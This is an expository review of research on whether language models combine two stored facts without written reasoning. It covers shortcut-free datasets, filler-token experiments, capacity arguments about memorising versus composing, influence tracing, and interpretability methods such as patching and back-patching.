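*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a test of three models with one to two billion weights on 20 chains of facts, such as the one from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris. Two of the models recalled every individual fact and the third missed only one, but each got just 11 or 12 of the 20 two-hop questions right in the first wording. Their typical mistake was to stop at the bridge entity, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's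 country. The same mistake with Ann would be to answer "Acme" when asked which city her employer is in.

A model that recalls each of two facts but wrongly answers the two-hop question combining them has neither retrieved nor derived the conclusion on that question. It may still do either when the question is worded differently. A correct answer doesn't show whether the model retrieved the conclusion or derived it.

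In the Eiffel Tower chain, a model can easily retrieve the answer directly. Texts about the tower often mention Paris, so the model can get from the tower to Paris without using France. If the models produced some of their correct answers in the small test this way, all three combined facts even less often than their scores indicate.

### Two-hop questions without shortcuts

SOCRATES ("Shortcut-Free Latent Reasoning") is a dataset of 7,232 cases designed to exclude correct answers that a model reaches without combining the two facts. Consider the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984, and the answer is the United States. A model could get this right without knowing her year of birth if its training text mentioned Johansson and the United States together, or if it guessed the United States because that is a common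 answer.

To deal with the first problem, the researchers who built SOCRATES searched 4.8 billion documents for the first and last item of each chain and removed the question if any document contained both. They also chose relations and facts carefully, and removed cases in which a model might guess the answer or get it from a partial match. These precautions matter, since the researchers found that 85% of the questions in an earlier two-hop dataset were open to shortcuts.

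On the questions that remained, the best models reached a latent composability of about 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. Latent composability excludes questions whose single facts the model doesn't know, so the gap can't be explained by models knowing less about years. A model may be able to recall the year someone was born and what happened in that year, and still almost never combine the two facts without writing out its reasoning. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they combined the same facts far more often.

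No single figure describes how well a model combines facts, because the results differ between countries and years. The bridge entity in Ann's case is a company, so neither 80% nor 5% is a good estimate for it.

The search also can't guarantee that a particular model was never trained on text that mentions the first and last items together. The companies behind the best models don't publish their training text, and 4.8 billion documents are only a sample of what such a model may have been trained on. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, draw no strong conclusion about how much of the success on real-world facts is memorised, because they consider text on this scale so difficult to filter. They also warn that artificial experiments can make models look worse than they are. One of their own examples is that models fail completely to combine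 two invented facts learned separately through fine-tuning.

### Greenblatt's chains of unrelated facts

Another way to avoid shortcuts is to ask questions that nobody is likely to have written about. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, did this in tests published around the start of 2026. Each chain begins with a question whose answer is a whole number, X, such as an element's atomic number or the age at which someone died. The next step uses X to identify something unrelated, such as the Xth US state to join the union or the winner of an award in the year 1900 + X. Three- and four-hop questions continue to the state's motto or the winner's date of birth.

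One two-hop question is "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium?" That number is 43, so the model has to find the winner for 1943. Few documents will connect technetium with that person. Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. He also avoided descriptions that work almost as names, such as "the 17th US president", which accompanies "Andrew Johnson" so often that a model hardly needs to look anything up.

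The models had to answer immediately. The table shows their scores on the question alone and on the question followed by filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 300).

| Model | Two hops, plain | Two hops, filler | Three hops, plain | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a much older model, got 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than its predecessor Opus 4, so newer models are not always better at these questions. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

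These are shares of all the questions, so they differ slightly from latent composability, but the difference hardly matters for the strongest models. Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the single facts and answered 96.8% of the chained questions correctly when it could reason in writing. GPT-4 may have known fewer of the facts, in which case some of its wrong answers come from not knowing a fact.

If Gemini 3 Pro got each link after the first right 60% of the time, independently of the others, it would answer 36% of the three-hop questions correctly, which is close to its actual 34%. It would also answer about 22% of the four-hop questions correctly, but it did far worse. This could be because a forward pass has room for only a few steps in a row, although the four-hop questions may also have been harder in other ways.

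The Gemini 3 Pro scores are less certain because developers can't switch off the model's written reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's reply for it and counted every response that came back with reasoning as wrong, but the service running the model may not have returned all of its reasoning. He estimated a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated the scores. He had limited replies to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and raising the limit made no substantial difference. The model also scored near chance on four-hop questions, which it should have answered well if it was using hidden reasoning. The unusual set-up could also have lowered Gemini's scores.

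How well known the facts are also matters, at least for some models. On a subset of two-hop questions that Greenblatt expected to involve more familiar facts, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%, which he could not confidently explain.

Models are much better at recalling two facts separately than at using one to find the next. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two numerical facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89.0% of the time and Opus 4.5 85.7%. Greenblatt then asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum. Gemini's accuracy fell to 36.0% and Opus 4.5's to 7.3%, although naming an element from its atomic number is easy on its own. Ann's case is like the second question, because the model must find Acme before it can look up Acme's city.

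### Why meaningless tokens help

Counting to 300 can help a model recall a Nobel laureate, probably because a transformer runs even meaningless tokens through all its layers, which gives it extra positions at which to compute something about the question before it has to answer. Filler doesn't add layers, so unlike a chain of thought, it can't make a single chain of steps longer.

Filler is also the same for every question, so it can't supply the bridge entity as a chain of thought would. A model that answers correctly with filler has still combined the facts internally, unless it memorised the answer.

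In earlier tests on mathematics problems, Greenblatt (2025, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*) found that models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler and that Claude 3 Opus was the first to benefit measurably. Filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition problems from 45% to 51%, and so did repeating the problem several times. Dots or meaningless Latin worked about as well as numbers.

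*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found a similar benefit from filler in two large open models. The test had 637 questions, such as what letter ends the name of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. With filler, accuracy rose from 61% to 70% for DeepSeek V3 and from 69% to 75% for Kimi K2. These scores are higher than most of Greenblatt's, but a letter is easier to guess than a laureate, and finding the last letter of a name doesn't really require recalling a second stored fact.

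Brauer and colleagues also found that filler placed before the question didn't help on their tasks. We would expect this if the model does useful computation at the filler positions, because computation at positions before the question can't use the question's content.

Adding filler to a prompt can help a model combine facts, which makes it harder to list the conclusions the model never draws. In Greenblatt's test, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two-hop questions rose by 14 percentage points when he added a row of numbers as filler, with no change to the weights. A model that fails to name Ann's city when asked plainly may still be able to derive it when filler is added.

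### Results from later in 2026

In September 2026, Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts that required an immediate answer. Several of the questions ended with the same steps but had different numbers of steps before them. In the shortest, the model had to work out which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The longer versions replaced "Belgrade" with a description from which the model first had to identify the city.

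| What stands in place of "Belgrade" | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade itself | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can manage chains of four or five hops, even when some of the facts are fairly rare, while Sol can manage two or three. The models Greenblatt had tested did much worse, scoring near chance on four hops. Astra and Sol seem to have answered without reasoning in writing. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of the answers, and Astra often failed on the longest chain, which it could presumably have solved with written reasoning.

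The study was informal. Subramani wrote the questions by hand, ran each one 20 to 50 times per model, and did not calculate margins of error. Running a question many times gives a good estimate for that question, but 24 prompts are too few to establish a general rate. No one checked whether a model might skip some of the steps, though Subramani thinks this unlikely for most questions.

A broader set of tests supports the same conclusion. *Think Fast*, a study from June 2026, measured the length of tasks that models fail half the time when they answer without written reasoning, where length is the time a person would need. It estimated this time horizon at three minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The study's median forecast, based on models released up to April 2026, was that the horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028. A follow-up in September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*,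 estimated that Astra's was probably 15 to 40 minutes.

That estimate is very rough because Astra got almost everything right on ten of the benchmarks. To get a plausible figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assumed Astra would fail them completely. The tests also include puzzles, mathematics and programming, so the horizon doesn't directly measure how well a model combines facts.

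Nobody outside OpenAI knows why Astra is so much better. Subramani favours the explanation that it is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once in a single forward pass. If the layers that supply Acme's city run before the model has identified Acme, running them again would give it another chance to retrieve the city. Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, treats the looped design as a rumour, and according to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence. If the rumour is true, Astra can perform more steps in a row for an immediate answer than its number of layers would suggest.

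### When the facts are in the prompt

All of these questions require the model to recall the facts from its weights. Putting the facts in the prompt tests whether recall is the difficult part. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for every hop, such as a list of a prize's winners in each possible year. When he also repeated the question and the tables, the model answered every two- and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. A general inability to take several steps without writing them down therefore doesn't explain its trouble with the original questions. But the tables also make the task much simpler, since the model only has to match a word in one table with the same word in the next.

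GPT-6 Astra also got every question right on a task called n-hop lookup in the September tests, with chains of up to ten steps, whereas GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. The researchers class this task as abstract reasoning rather than knowledge, so the links were probably in the prompt. If they were, the contrast between ten steps on this task and four or five on Subramani's questions would be similar to the one in Opus 4.5.

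Smaller models can fail even when the prompt contains all the facts. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of several designs from scratch, with up to eight billion weights, on at least a trillion tokens of text. In one test, the prompt gave three people's birth years and matched each of three other people to one of the first three born in the same year. The model then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Picking one of the three years at random would be right 33.3% of the time. The transformers with eight billion weights got about 50%, and every other model stayed within five points of chance. With 500 tokens of unrelated text in between, even the larger transformers lost most of their advantage.

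The same models almost always succeeded when asked for a birth year that the prompt stated directly, so their difficulty was in following a link to a fact. Allen-Zhu tested them after pretraining but before the further training that turns a model into an assistant, and recommends including simple two-hop examples in the pretraining text from early on. Balesni and colleagues tested models that had been through that further training, such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, and found that models could combine two invented facts without written reasoning when both were in the prompt. Size alone therefore doesn't explain Allen-Zhu's result, and the amount and kind of text a model has seen probably matter too.

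By putting the facts in the prompt, researchers can also check whether a model that answers the whole question can answer its parts. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 two documents that together contained the answer to a two-hop question. They first removed every question that a model could answer with either document missing. When everything was in English, Gemma answered both sub-questions correctly in 14% of the cases where it got the two-hop question wrong. The highest figure for any language was 18%, for Chinese. These percentages are shares of the wrong answers, so they can't be compared directly with the compositionality gap.

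The model also answered some two-hop questions correctly despite failing only the sub-question about the bridge entity. These made up 7% of its correct two-hop answers in English, and 33% when the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language. The model was apparently using information about the bridge entity that it could not produce when asked, rather than taking a shortcut. The first document contributed to these answers at least as much as usual in most of the language combinations. Adding other documents on similar topics also made the model do much worse. Latent composability leaves out every question on which the model misses even one fact, so it may leave out some that the model answers by combining facts.

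## How can one test whether a correct two-hop answer was memorised?

Removing every question whose first and last items appear in the same document, as the SOCRATES researchers did, makes memorised answers less likely but can't exclude them. Another approach relies on the model's limited capacity, since memorising the answer to every two-hop question takes much more capacity than storing single facts and combining them. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) trained small transformers on invented people, measured how much each one could learn, and inferred from this how it found its answers.

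### Three ways to store the answers

The questions have the form "Who is Bob's boss's best friend?" Suppose there are *N* people, and each has *R* randomly assigned relations to others, such as boss, mother or best friend. Picking out one of *N* people takes log₂ *N* bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For 1,000 people this is about 10 bits.

A model could store every two-hop answer in a table. With *N* people to start from and *R* choices for each of the two relations, the table would have *N*·*R*² entries. Storing only the *N*·*R* single facts would take much less space, and the model could use this store twice, first to look up Bob's boss and then to look up her best friend.

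A transformer can't easily do this, because each layer runs only once in a forward pass. When the model has found Bob's boss, the layers that supplied her name have already run. It can get around this by keeping a second copy of the single facts in later layers, which doubles the cost. For 1,000 people and 17 relations, the three schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Bits needed | For 1,000 people, 17 relations | Parameters, at 2 bits each |
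|---|---|---|---|
| Table of all two-hop answers | *N*·*R*²·log₂ *N* | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |
| One store of single facts, used twice | *N*·*R*·log₂ *N* | 169,000 | 85,000 |
| Two copies of the store, at different depths | 2·*N*·*R*·log₂ *N* | 339,000 | 169,000 |

The full calculation by Johnston and colleagues also includes people's names, which take about 38.5 bits each, and four properties such as employer and city of birth. A model needs to store the names only once under any of the schemes.

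With three hops, the table would grow to about 49 million bits, while three copies of the store would take about 508,000. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of layers a model needs grows linearly with the number of hops, as one would expect if each hop needs its own copy of the store. The amount of training data needed grew exponentially with the number of hops.

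"Acme is in Lyon" is the second fact needed to answer "In which city is Ann's employer?" and the first needed to answer "In which country is Acme's city?" If the two-copy scheme is right, a model that answers both questions immediately may store this fact at two depths, and an edit might have to change both copies.

### How much fits in a parameter

Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured the figure of 2 bits per parameter in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of invented people. They had drawn the details at random, so they knew the biographies contained 47.6 bits of information per person on top of the name. To estimate how much a model had stored, they subtracted its remaining uncertainty about the names and details from the total, ignoring how well it predicted the other words. When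 the training text stated each fact 1,000 times, the best models held at least 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. When it stated each fact 100 times, the figure fell to about 1 bit.

These biographies contain a version of Ann's case. They state a person's employer and the city where the person works, which is always the city of the employer's headquarters. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore count no extra bits for the city and in effect treat it as a derived belief. But their models might have memorised the city for each person. With 263 employers, this would have taken up to 8 more bits per person, which their calculation would not have included.

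Other researchers have arrived at quite different figures:

- Johnston and colleagues measured about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts.
- Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 with random strings, which contain no pattern to learn.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 for another family of transformers, also on random data.

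The constant therefore has to be measured on models and data like those in the test, and it covers only storage. A model with ample room to store some facts may still be too small to reason with them. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models could predict missing links in a network of facts, and estimated that they could handle at most 0.008 bits per parameter of the information needed to search the network. This is a different quantity from the 2 bits for storage, so one can't compare the two directly.

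### Two copies without written reasoning, one with it

Johnston and colleagues trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, most of them four layers deep, on facts about 1,000 to 250,000 people. The relations had no structure, so someone's child did not necessarily have that person as a parent. The training set contained every fact as a one-hop question, plus ten two-hop questions for each one-hop question. Training continued until the models had almost stopped improving, typically after about 160 billion tokens.

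For example, a model with 250,000 parameters might correctly answer every two-hop question about 1,000 people with 17 relations each. Storing those answers in a table would take 11.5 bits per parameter (ignoring names and properties), several times more than anyone has measured. Storing two copies of the single facts would take 1.4 bits per parameter, and one copy would take 0.7. The table is therefore clearly impossible, but choosing between one copy and two requires a fairly exact estimate of how much a parameter can hold.

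The real models made mistakes, so the researchers used each model's two-hop errors to estimate how many single facts it was missing. When the models had to answer immediately, the smallest did little better than guess. Larger ones came close to the limit of 2 bits per parameter, assuming two copies of each fact, and then levelled off as they ran out of facts to learn. The other two schemes fitted much less well. When the models wrote down the intermediate person first, they learned more facts than they could have stored twice, and approached the limit for storing each fact once. This makes sense because once the boss's name is in the text, the model can look her up in the same layers on the next forward pass.

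The evidence against a table is much stronger than the evidence for two copies. With 17 relations, a table needs 8.5 times as many bits as two copies, so even a large error in the assumed 2 bits per parameter wouldn't make a table fit the results. Two copies need only twice as many bits as one. Assuming two copies, the estimates came close to 2 bits per parameter, although similar models had held only 1.6 on single facts. If 1.6 is the limit, the models must have needed somewhat less than two full copies, unless the rough conversion from two-hop errors to missing facts was off. Johnston and colleagues don't consider the result conclusive, since they had to test the storage scheme and the 2-bit figure together. Models with 12 layers showed a similar but less consistent pattern.

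### Questions left out of training

The three schemes also predict different mistakes. Suppose Carol is both Bob's boss and Dan's sister. A researcher can leave "Who is Bob's boss's best friend?" out of the training set but include "Who is Bob's boss's mother?" and "Who is Dan's sister's best friend?" The model then has some practice at using each fact in the right position, but has never seen the two facts together. The researcher can also remove these two-hop questions and leave only the single facts.

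| What the training set contains | Table | Two copies | One store used twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two-hop question itself | right | right | right |
| Both facts, each in the same position in other two-hop questions | wrong | right | right |
| Both facts, but at least one of them only as a one-hop question | wrong | wrong | right |

The two-copy model fails in the last case because learning to answer a one-hop question requires training only one of the copies. Johnston and colleagues tried seven versions of this test, and the results matched the two-copy scheme's predictions. In one version, they removed only complete questions, and the models that answered immediately could still answer them. In the other six, they removed every two-hop question with a particular person, relation or pair of these in a given position, and the models failed.

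When the models wrote out their reasoning, the results were less consistent. They always answered correctly when the second fact had never appeared in a two-hop question. They always failed when the first person had never appeared in one, and results were mixed in the remaining cases. A single reusable store of facts should have worked every time. The researchers suspect that the models were less likely to write a name in a position where it had never appeared in training. A model can evidently have an efficient way to store facts and still not use it for every question.

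Experiments with deeper models showed an exception to the last row of the table. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained eight-layer models on invented facts and found that, after long training, a fact that had appeared only on its own could serve as the first hop but never as the second. Zhang and colleagues found the same asymmetry. Ye and colleagues also removed some facts from the second hop while leaving them in the first, and the models failed only on questions that needed those facts as the second hop.

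The same pattern appears when the training text is in ordinary language. In one experiment in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models correctly answered 54% of new two-hop questions about people who had appeared in two-hop statements during pretraining, but only 1% of those about people who had not. They recalled 83% of the single facts about the first group and 75% of those about the second, so missing facts explain little of the difference.

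If the problem is that a transformer can't return to its earlier layers, letting it do so should help. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers of their model share weights with the bottom four, so that it ran the same layers twice. It then correctly answered 97% of the questions whose second fact had appeared only on its own, and 74% to 79% when the facts came from Wikidata and were written in natural language.

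A looped model doesn't automatically use one store for both hops. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested one on questions about entities that had never appeared in a two-hop training example, and it got at most 1.2% right. They had trained it on far fewer two-hop questions per fact. They then built three versions that pass the intermediate entity to the second run in the form in which a model reads a word. Two of the three reached 98–100% when trained only to predict the answer.

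Language models learn to predict every token, however, and training the new models this way made them worse. The best version peaked at an average of 78% and then declined, with runs ending between 14% and 86%. Johnston and colleagues also trained their models only on the answers, so their findings may not hold for models trained in the usual way.

### Small models that kept to memorised answers

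Whether a model memorises or combines can depend on how often it sees each kind of question. In the main experiment of Johnston and colleagues, each person had 17 relations, so there were 17 times as many distinct two-hop questions as one-hop questions. The training set contained ten two-hop questions for each one-hop question, so a particular two-hop question appeared a little over half as often as a particular one-hop question. With only four relations per person and the same ten-to-one ratio, it appeared 2.5 times as often.

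Some small models then learned almost no single facts and memorised two-hop answers instead. They stored about as much information as the table scheme predicts, and they failed on every kind of question left out of training. In belief-change terms, such a model has conclusions in its base without the premises. For example, it could name the city of Ann's employer but not the employer.

These models had enough capacity to do much better by combining facts. The researchers think the models filled it with two-hop answers first, because these reduced the average error fastest. To learn the single facts, the models would then have had to lose some of these answers and do worse for a while, which training doesn't readily allow. Morris and colleagues observed a better outcome on ordinary text, where models memorised until they were full and then began to learn general patterns.

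We don't know which of these better describes how large models learn two-hop facts. Balesni and colleagues point out that the ratio of two-hop to single facts probably matters, and that it is unclear whether the ratio in real pretraining text favours combining single facts.

### Probes for the intermediate answer

An easier test might be to look for the intermediate person in the model's hidden states. If the model answers by way of Carol, its hidden states should contain some sign of her, but they need not if it uses a table. Johnston and colleagues trained linear probes to read the intermediate person from the hidden states at the name, at the relations and at all of these positions together. A probe with no information about that person would have had an error score of 6.47 (lower is better).

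The probe results were the opposite of what was expected. For two models with 890,000 parameters, the best probe scored 4.64 on the one that had memorised its answers and 5.46 on the one that seemed to combine facts. Carol was also barely easier to find than someone with an unrelated connection to Bob, with best scores of 3.67 and 3.76 in the largest model. The probes failed to separate the two kinds of model, although the capacity measurements and the questions left out of training both did.

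Even when a probe finds the intermediate entity in a model's hidden states, the model may not be using it to derive the answer. Ye and colleagues could read the entity from their model's hidden states in 92.1% of cases early in training, when the model had memorised its training questions but couldn't yet answer new ones.

### Tracing answers to training documents

If a model's training data is public, one can search it for the documents a particular answer came from. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that searches the several trillion tokens on which the OLMo models were trained and shows, within moments, which parts of an answer appear there word for word. Because the system looks for long, distinctive matches, a one-word answer such as "Lyon" is useless, but the sentence "Ann works in Lyon" might lead to a document that contains it.

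Such a match would show only that the model could have memorised the fact, and the lack of a match wouldn't rule out memorisation.

Influence functions get closer to cause and effect. As Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) explains, they estimate how much a single training document shaped a model's answer. The obvious way to find out would be to remove the document and train the model again, but this is far too expensive. Influence functions approximate the result from the finished model:

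influence of document *x* ≈ −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, *f* is the log-probability of the answer and *L* is the model's error on the document. The last term gives the direction in which the document changes the weights, *H*⁻¹ adjusts this for the curvature of the error over the whole training set, and the first term measures how sensitive *f* is to a change in the weights.

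In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were somewhere in the 5 million. The documents that influenced one calculation also tended to influence others of the same kind, often because they demonstrated the procedure.

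These results suggest that if the model memorised Ann's city, documents that mention both Ann and Lyon should have the most influence on its answer. If it combined two facts, the most influential documents should be about Ann's job or Acme's location, perhaps along with texts that relate other people to their employers' cities. Ruis and colleagues did not test this. Their mathematical questions involved no chains of stored facts, and the models wrote out their reasoning, so the contrast between memorised and calculated answers may be sharper in their results than for two-hop answers given immediately.

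Ranking all the pretraining data for one question with this method would take about as much compute as pretraining, so Ruis and colleagues searched a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, which could easily have missed the document that mattered. The method also leaves out the attention blocks and relies on several other approximations. A team at Georgia Tech (2026) has since traced a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on a much larger corpus of 1.26 billion documents, but they were studying which kinds of text help with social reasoning and science questions, rather than where a particular answer came from.

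Even a perfect ranking of training documents by their influence on the answer could be ambiguous. A staff page that lists Ann under "Acme, Lyon" teaches the model her employer, Acme's location and her city. If this page ranked first, we still wouldn't know which of those facts the model used.

### Large deployed models

We can learn little about memorisation from the capacity of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The latest GPTKB list has 38.4 million facts about 1.6 million entities, or 24 per entity. If every fact led to an entity with 24 facts of its own, there would be about 920 million two-hop answers. At 21 bits each, they would take 19 billion bits and fit into roughly 10 billion parameters. A large model can state more facts than this list contains, but it may well have room for a great many two-hop answers.

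The training text limits memorisation more tightly than the model's capacity does. A model can't memorise a two-hop answer that no document states or suggests, and rare facts are hard to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without junk. (When the useful text was marked with a special token, they stored half as much.) Greenblatt's question asks for the Nobel laureate of the year you get by adding the atomic number of technetium to 1900. A correct answer is therefore good evidence of composition, even though the model would have had room to memorise the name.

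Most companies don't publish the size of their models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates it from how many facts a model can state correctly, assuming that each parameter holds a roughly fixed amount of knowledge. This estimate can't be used in a capacity test, because it assumes what the test would have to establish.

Questions left out of training are more useful, because a model that answers enough of them can't be relying on memorised answers alone. For a closed model, researchers can only choose questions that nobody is likely to have written about. Success on these questions doesn't show whether the model stores one copy of each fact or two, which would be particularly hard to determine for GPT-6 Astra if it runs some of its layers more than once. It also doesn't show how the model answers common questions. The model may combine facts about technetium and the Nobel Prize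 but have memorised the Eiffel Tower's city.

Tracing can test a particular answer, but outsiders can do it only for models with public weights and training data, and it works best when the influential documents each mention only one of the two facts. It also can't rule out that the model both stores the answer and derives it. Under the definition used by Morris and colleagues, a model has memorised only the information it holds beyond what general knowledge would supply. If that general knowledge includes Ann's employer and Acme's location, a separately stored "Ann works in Lyon" counts as zero bits. Someone editing the model to give Ann a new employer would still have to change that stored statement.

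## What happens inside the network when it answers a two-hop question?

A model that answers two-hop questions left out of its training must be combining facts, but researchers can't tell how from its answers alone. They therefore try to read the bridge entity from the model's hidden states during the forward pass, and they alter those states to see whether the answer changes. The two methods sometimes lead to different conclusions.

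### Tools for reading and changing hidden states

The simplest way to read a hidden state is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It converts a state from an earlier layer into a ranked list of likely next tokens, a step the model normally performs only after its last layer. If "Acme" ranks high, the state probably contains something about Acme. The method works well in late layers but often gives meaningless results in early ones, where the model may encode the same information differently.

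Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, developed the Jacobian lens to correct for this. As Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, it estimates how a small change to the state *h*^(ℓ) after layer ℓ would change the final states at that position and all later ones, averaged over a thousand texts:

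*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*^(final) / ∂*h*^(ℓ)

Multiplying a state by *J*_ℓ translates it into the form the last layer uses, which the usual conversion turns into a list of words. The state makes the model more likely to say these words, either immediately or later. The lens can only show single tokens, which may be ambiguous. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photo", which might stand for photoperiodism or something else.

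Patchscopes uses the model itself to decode a hidden state. Researchers write a second prompt that contains short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with a placeholder. They replace the placeholder with the hidden state, and the model continues the text. If it writes a description of Acme, the state contained enough information to identify Acme.

Patching means replacing one of the model's internal states with one from another run. Researchers test what an answer depends on by patching a state while the model answers the original question.

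### The hop-by-hop account

Suppose Ann works for Acme and a model has to complete "The city of the employer of Ann is". On the most common account, early layers identify Acme at the word "Ann", because both "employer" and "Ann" have appeared by that point. Attention blocks in the middle layers pass this to the last word, "is", where later layers supply Acme's city.

Two studies from 2024 tested this account on open models. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They used the logit lens to measure how strongly the model's internal state at the end of the song title represented him, and compared this with the same measurement for a prompt about another song, such as "Thriller". At the best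 layer, the original prompt scored higher in 71% of cases with the smallest Llama 2 model and 78% with the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

To test the second hop, they nudged the state in the direction that raised this score and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer it did in 61–65% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, and larger models did no better. The results varied greatly by question type. With the largest model, 12 of the 52 types (23%) showed signs of both hops in more than 64% of cases, the rate expected if each hop showed up 80% of the time. Some other types showed almost no sign of the full path.

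The second-hop test records only the direction of the change, so a tiny shift in the answer counts as much as a large one. On the other hand, the researchers looked at one layer at a time and only at the first token of the bridge entity's name, so they could easily have missed some cases of composition.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used Patchscopes to find where each hop takes place. They built 82,020 questions and removed those that a model could answer with part of the question missing. For example, they dropped a question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" if the model answered "Yoko Ono" when asked for "the spouse of Imagine". They could read the bridge entity at the last token of the subject for 46–75% of the questions that a model answered correctly, depending on the model. The table shows the average layer at which each entity first became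 readable.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, at the subject | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |

The bridge entity came first in every model, though by only a small margin in the largest. Each column averages over the cases in which its entity was readable, so the two columns don't cover exactly the same questions.

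Biran and colleagues also looked for signs that information moved from the subject to the last token. They blocked attention between the two positions for seven layers at a time, to see if the model would stop answering correctly, and tried to read the bridge entity at the last token. At least one of these methods detected a transfer in 78–97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers.

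### Feeding a later state back into an earlier layer

The bridge entity was often readable even when the model got the two-hop question wrong. In Llama 3 8B, Biran and colleagues found it in 46% of both the right and the wrong cases, but it first appeared at layer 11.9 on average in the wrong cases and at layer 8.9 in the right ones. This suggests that the model sometimes identifies the bridge entity only after the layers that could supply its attribute have run.

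They tested this with a method they call back-patching. They recorded a hidden state after a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the state at the same position in an earlier layer. The layers in between could then process that state again. Back-patching corrected 32–66% of the wrong answers to questions for which the model knew both facts, depending on the model and the position.

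These figures count a question as corrected if any choice of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so a single choice made in advance would correct fewer answers. Biran and colleagues don't consider back-patching a practical way to answer questions, and expect a chain of thought to work far better. But back-patching shows that the model often had the information it needed, and that running some layers again was enough to produce the right answer.

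Later work on looped models, which run the same layers twice, fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that in an ordinary network trained from scratch, the lower layers built the bridge entity correctly, but training on single facts mainly taught the upper layers to output such entities rather than reason from them.

### Swapping Texas for California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the two hops in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers built a partial copy of the model from 30 million features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and worked out which features influenced which others. One path went from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" together to Austin. They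 also found a shortcut to Austin that worked alongside this path.

Because the copy was imperfect, the researchers also intervened on the real model. They suppressed its features for Texas and activated the ones for California, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the features for Dallas instead, it named the capitals of other states.

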